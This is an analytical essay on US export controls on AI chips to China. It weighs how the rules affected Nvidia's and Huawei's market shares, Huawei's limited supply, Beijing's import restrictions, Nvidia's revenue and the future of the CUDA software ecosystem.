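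*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), a Rhodium Group analysis, shows why defects hurt AI chips in particular. About 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on one silicon wafer. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 580 survive, a yield of 97%. Only 66 of Nvidia's much larger A100s fit on the same wafer, so 20 defects leave 46, a yield of 70%. SMIC's real yields are much lower. Sources told CSIS that about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend 910B dies on each SMIC wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times reported 40% in February 2025, but CSIS's sources disputed that figure.

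In December 2025, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concluded in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that "Huawei is not a rising competitor." He compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and estimated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, they would provide only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. Lennart Heim also considers Huawei's shortage of chips a bigger problem than the chips' performance, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025).

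McGuire's comparison uses Nvidia's worldwide output, which is the right measure of which country will have more computing power but not of who will sell chips to Alibaba. Huawei could remain tiny compared with Nvidia and still take most of a Chinese market that Nvidia cannot enter.

McGuire's case also leaves open whether the chip rules are needed to hold Huawei back. The equipment controls limit Huawei's supply, and the chip rules add nothing to that limit. If the United States denied China chipmaking equipment but kept selling it Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have few chips to sell and would face a strong competitor for every customer.

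Defenders answer that this would give China the computing power the controls are meant to deny it. McGuire estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese executives have said that the shortage hurts. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a Tencent cloud executive, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources the company's "most severe problem".

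Defenders of the chip rule have to justify it by the computing power it denies China, and it denied China very little in the first year of the controls.

### The case against the year between the rules

Allen supports export controls but thinks the United States has often used them in the worst way, by choosing to "regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement". In the CSIS report, he argues that this approach has nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and none of the strategic benefits. He says it describes the first Trump administration and much of the Biden administration's record, and his main example is the year after October 2022.

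According to CSIS's government sources, officials expected the October 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The officials realised that Nvidia might design a chip for China that met only one of the rule's two thresholds, but they assumed this would take several years, as designing a new AI chip usually does.

They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Each chip contains tiny electrical fuses, which Nvidia normally blows to switch off a defective part so that the rest still works. Nvidia made the A800 by using the same fuses to slow the A100's connections to other chips. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

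Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It did not act until October 2023. When companies asked BIS for longer delays before new rules took effect, it replied that a six-month delay to the October 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers "stockpile" parts for supercomputers. Chinese companies had nearly twice that long to buy A800s before the October 2023 rule.

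DeepSeek shows what Chinese firms could do with such chips. It reported using 2,788,000 H800 GPU hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This greatly understates what the model cost, because it covers only the final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. CSIS judged V3 and its successor, R1, broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024. Both appeared more than a year after BIS had stopped sales of the H800.

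DeepSeek had a reason to say it used H800s even if it had not, because admitting to using H100s would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. But the analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, finds the claim credible because many of DeepSeek's software techniques make sense only for chips with slow connections. These techniques suggest that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, though it may also own other chips.

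DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. CSIS interprets this as the effect of using H800s instead of H100s. If he is right, even the flawed rule slowed Chinese developers somewhat.

The loophole has less to do with Huawei than Allen's argument suggests. It was so wide that Nvidia kept nearly all its Chinese customers during that year, and Huawei's known orders were tiny by comparison. Chinese companies got their computing power before Nvidia lost them as customers. The main competitive harm from the year itself was that these companies had warning, and so had time to test Huawei's chips and adapt software before they had to depend on them. Nobody has measured how much that helped Huawei.

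*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) raises a more radical objection, that better software lets developers train strong models on weaker chips, so limits based on hardware performance keep losing their effect. On that view, closing the loophole in December 2022 would have achieved little. Allen answers that US companies can use the same techniques on far more chips, and asks how far ahead DeepSeek would be if it had been able to buy chips freely.

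### Rhodium's prediction and the H20

The October 2023 rule closed the loophole for the A800 and H800. In November 2023 Goujon and Kleinhans thought it would also discourage new attempts, and they summed up its message to designers of high-performance chips for China as "don't even bother", because "the rules will catch up". They had good grounds, since BIS had just restricted the A800, H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 within a year or so of their release and had disrupted AMD's plans for a Chinese version of its own accelerators.

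Nvidia still made a chip for China that complied with the new rules, the H20, and reportedly shipped a million of them there in 2024. TrendForce had predicted more accurately in October 2023 that Nvidia and AMD would plan products to comply with the rules.

Rhodium was right that the US government would eventually restrict the chips Nvidia made for China, since it required a licence for the H20. But Nvidia kept trying to sell more powerful chips to China. It developed the B30A, a Chinese version of its newer Blackwell chips, which President Trump declined to let it sell, according to McGuire. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100. Goujon and Kleinhans underestimated how cheaply Nvidia could adapt an existing design. A company that can produce a Chinese version in months may profit from it even if it expects to lose the market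 in a year or two.

Chinese customers found the H20 useful for more than running finished models. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code and could confirm only that it was written for recent Nvidia data-center chips. The claim therefore depends on Tencent's word, and Tencent, like DeepSeek, had a reason to name a legal chip.

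With the H20, the United States again let China buy a useful chip under the threat of a future ban. It made a similar mistake with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that restrictions were coming, but they took effect only in December. By then, industry sources told CSIS, Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of production.

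### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about why Chinese companies switched to Chinese chips. Huang blames Washington, while defenders of the controls point to Beijing. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to use Chinese chips by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales. That fits both views, because Beijing may have been following a long-standing plan or reacting to three years of US restrictions. The best evidence would be what Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose freely.

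Whether Huawei could supply the customers it gained also matters. If it could not, the SIA's mechanism stalls because Huawei cannot turn its protected market into sales and reinvest the proceeds. Much of the harm then falls on Chinese AI companies, as BIS intended.

Nvidia's revenue grew despite the lost sales in China. Its quarterly revenue had just risen 85% from a year earlier, to $81.62 billion, when Huang said that it had largely conceded China, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. That growth supports Allen's point about the shortage, but it does not settle Huang's claim about dependence on US technology, because revenue figures do not show how many Chinese programmers have switched from CUDA to Huawei's CANN.

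## What sales and supply from 2024 to 2026 show

Nvidia has clearly lost market share in China since 2024, but the size of the loss depends on which chips one counts. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that its share of the Chinese AI chip market was "zero". The market researcher IDC put it at 34% for the first half of that year.

### Market shares and what they measure

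IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, including roughly 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came third with a 7% share.

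The brokerage Bernstein sees a much faster fall, and put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40% each in 2025. ABC News does not say whether Bernstein measured chips or money. TrendForce measures the market in AI servers, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) gives TrendForce's figures for groups of suppliers. The 66% for 2024 in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

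| Estimate | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2024 | 66% | Not given |
| IDC, 2025 | 55% | 20% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| TrendForce, 2025 | Part of 34% for all foreign suppliers | Part of 46% for Chinese chip suppliers |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | Part of 21% for all foreign suppliers | Part of 56% for Chinese chip suppliers |
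| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

TrendForce separately counts chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. It puts their market share at 20% in 2025 and forecasts 23% for 2026.

Chip counts can mislead because the chips differ so much. Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many chips as Huawei in IDC's 2025 count. If all of Nvidia's had been H20s and all of Huawei's had been 910B2s, Huawei's would have had 94% as much total peak computing power (812,000 × 376 against 2.2 million × 148), and Nvidia's would have had nearly seven times as much total memory bandwidth. The real mix was different because Huawei also sold the two-die 910C, and some of Nvidia's chips were probably more powerful than the H20.

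The larger problem is which Nvidia chips IDC counted. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia wrote that it could still ship products not under export controls to China, such as gaming and workstation GPUs, but was "effectively foreclosed" from the market for data-center computing. Its licensed sales of the H200, the only advanced data-center chip it was delivering there, were less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue that quarter. Even at a low price of $20,000 each, that would be fewer than 45,000 chips.

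Most of IDC's 678,000 units must therefore be something else, possibly workstation cards installed in servers, older stock or smuggled chips. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that IDC did not specify the products or say whether it included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia cannot sell in China without a licence.

This largely reconciles the figures. Huang was presumably talking about advanced data-center chips that Nvidia itself sold in China, and IDC about a wider group. The same difference affects a claim by Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, who said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei admits data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. By IDC's count, Nvidia was still 106,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year, but Xu is almost certainly right if only licensed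 data-center accelerators count. A breakdown of IDC's Nvidia figure by model would settle most of the disagreement.

### Why sales did not recover when Washington relaxed its limits

In 2024 Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a US licence, and they bought it in large numbers. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled to $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, according to *Segment Information*, a table in its annual report. Buyers chose the H20 even though Huawei's 910B had higher peak computing power. They may have preferred Nvidia's faster memory and familiar software, or Huawei may have had too few chips to sell. More than a year after BIS issued the October 2023 rule, Nvidia was still China's largest AI chip supplier by a wide margin.

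In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth was the H20's main advantage over Huawei's chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Its revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending 27 April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next.

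Washington then reversed course and began reviewing H20 licences in late July. Some Chinese customers had them within weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August. It never sold that inventory. Nvidia says the Chinese government restricted the sales, and TrendForce reports that Beijing had urged technology companies to avoid the chip.

On 15 September 2025 China's antitrust regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the degraded products that US rules required. In the regulator's view, this broke the commitment to fair treatment that Nvidia had made to China as a condition of buying the networking company Mellanox.

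The H200, which President Trump approved for sale in December 2025, met the same resistance. The US government granted the first licences in February 2026. Beijing had still not cleared any imports at the start of March, according to *Nvidia Posts $120bn Profit While China Sits Empty-Handed* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that the first chips shipped in the quarter to 26 July.

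Unnamed sources in 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. The US had approved purchases of up to 100,000 per company. Citing Reuters, 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026) says that Chinese companies need Beijing's permission even for Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

US conditions still made the H200 harder to sell. Nvidia says the licences cover "small amounts" for specific customers. Each chip also has to go through the United States for inspection, which subjects it to a 25% import tariff that Nvidia has been unable to pass on to customers. But Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what its licences allow, so Beijing's restrictions have limited sales more than US ones since mid-2025.

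The failed recovery of Nvidia's sales in China is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese companies want, since ByteDance and Tencent took the H200s they could get. It does show that Washington could not undo the effect of its controls by lifting them, which is strong evidence against the view that easing the rules would bring Nvidia's customers back.

The timing suggests that Beijing's policy was partly a response to the rules. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for years, yet Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, so officials did not prevent those purchases, even if they discouraged them. Officials became much stricter after April 2025. ServerNews, summarising The Register, says that the H20 ban prompted an alarmed Beijing to take emergency measures while Nvidia waited for permission to sell. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of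 of local market* (2026), also links the push for domestic chips to "successive waves" of US controls.

Another explanation for the timing is that Beijing could turn Nvidia away only once it had a domestic alternative, which Huawei's fast-growing shipments provided in 2025. On this view, officials carried out an old plan as soon as they could, and the H20 ban at most led them to act sooner. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, had already increased its revenue about 44-fold in the first half of 2025, to $402.7 million. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, told Fortune (2025) that this took the company from "tiny to small", but also that banning the H20 was effectively handing the market to local suppliers.

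Both explanations are probably partly true, but the evidence points to a reaction to the April 2025 decision much more than to the rules of 2022 and 2023. Those rules did make a reaction likely, because they left China dependent on a deliberately weakened product that Washington could withdraw at any time. Records of when and why Beijing decided to restrict purchases would settle the matter. Without them, the best test would be for Beijing to stop requiring import approvals while H200 licences remained available. If Chinese companies then bought up to their limits, that would show that Beijing's policy had kept them from buying.

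### How many chips Huawei can supply

IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped just over 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier but only around 15% higher than in the previous six months. That slowdown could come from the timing of deliveries or from differences between IDC's two reports, but a limit on Huawei's production would also explain it.

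Shipments are an unreliable guide to what China can manufacture. Huawei shipped about 1.38 million accelerators from January 2025 to June 2026. If each had two dies, like the 910C, they would have needed about 2.8 million, slightly fewer than the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis attributes to TSMC. So Huawei could in principle have made nearly all of these accelerators with dies produced in Taiwan.

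In practice, Huawei cannot have relied on that stock alone. It had used some of the dies by the end of 2024, and by June 2026 it was selling the newer Ascend 950 series, which needs new dies. SMIC must be making a growing share, but IDC's totals do not show how large that share is or whether SMIC has improved its low yields.

High-bandwidth memory is the other likely constraint. A one-year stockpile from December 2024 would have run out by the first half of 2026, but Huawei's shipments were still rising then, so it either had a larger stockpile or found another source. Detailed teardowns of the Ascend 950 would show who makes its dies and memory. Together with data on SMIC's production volumes, they would largely settle how fast Huawei can grow.

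ServerNews reports that Huawei plans two versions of the Ascend 960 for 2027 and an Ascend 970 for 2028. The 970 is planned to have 288 gigabytes of memory running at 14.4 terabytes per second, 3.6 times as fast as the H20's. These specifications don't show how many chips Huawei will be able to make.

Huawei has more demand than it can meet. Xu said that the company lacks the capacity to satisfy customers even inside China, and gave this as a reason why it would not threaten Nvidia abroad for some time. This statement is more convincing than his claim about sales because it does not make Huawei look good. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China also told ABC News that demand still exceeded supply, and the same report cites several recent smuggling cases as evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips. The state is adding to demand too. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that China plans to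 invest about two trillion yuan ($294 billion) in data centers.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which avoids both the US restriction on exports to China and Beijing's import approvals. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot's reported dependence suggests that a leading developer chooses Nvidia chips when Beijing's import policy does not apply, although a shortage of Ascend chips would also lead it to rent them.

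The shortage supports the argument for the controls. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by about half as many. Other Chinese suppliers made up part of the difference, but companies like Moonshot evidently still cannot get all the computing power they want in China.

The limited supply also complicates the argument that the controls gave Huawei its customers, because a supplier that can already sell every chip it makes gains no immediate sales when a competitor leaves. A larger protected market will help Huawei only as fast as SMIC and the memory suppliers can expand production. TrendForce nevertheless expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

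### Nvidia's revenue and the future of CUDA

The figures below, from Nvidia's annual report and its August 2026 filing, show how much less China matters to the company than before. They are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Customers headquartered in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
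| Year to January 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 12.4 | 177.8 | 7% |

The China column is easy to misread because Nvidia assigns revenue by the headquarters of its direct customer. The column includes chips that Chinese server makers buy, even if the servers go elsewhere, but excludes chips that Chinese developers rent from foreign cloud companies. It also includes gaming cards and every other Nvidia product. This explains how revenue from Chinese customers nearly doubled from a year earlier, to $7.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, although Nvidia considered itself shut out of China's data-center market. H200s accounted for less than $0.9 billion of that revenue.

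China's share fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It also raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027 and assumes none from data-center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

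If that forecast holds, Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year will be about $424 billion. Capturing all of the $50 billion Chinese market that Huang describes would have added only about 12%. Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" in its August filing, so it probably could not have supplied all those chips on top of its other orders. This supports Allen's argument that lost Chinese sales cost Nvidia little while its chips are scarce.

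Nvidia is also worried about programmers. It wrote in its August filing that its exclusion from China had helped competitors "build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". CUDA has protected Nvidia because developers write software for the chips most people own, and people buy chips that already have software. By IDC's count, Nvidia's rivals supplied 45% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025 and 66% in the first half of 2026. Engineers who use those chips have to work with something other than CUDA.

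They could then take their habits and software beyond China. Nvidia warns in its filing that demand for its products could fall if people run popular open AI models mainly on competitors' hardware. Many leading open models are Chinese, and if their developers prepare them for Ascend first, a company in another country might find Huawei's chips the easier choice. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools that make them easier for other developers to use.

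HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, says that leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, suggests that the most demanding work has moved away from Nvidia the least. This is plausible because switching to Ascend is much easier for running finished models than for training new ones. Moonshot's reported need to rent chips abroad also supports this view.

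Huawei's lack of chips to export limits the threat outside China for now. Nvidia's revenue would reflect a loss of developers only after it had become hard to reverse. Better early signs would be which hardware Chinese developers use to train their largest new models, and whether they release software for Ascend before, or instead of, a CUDA version.
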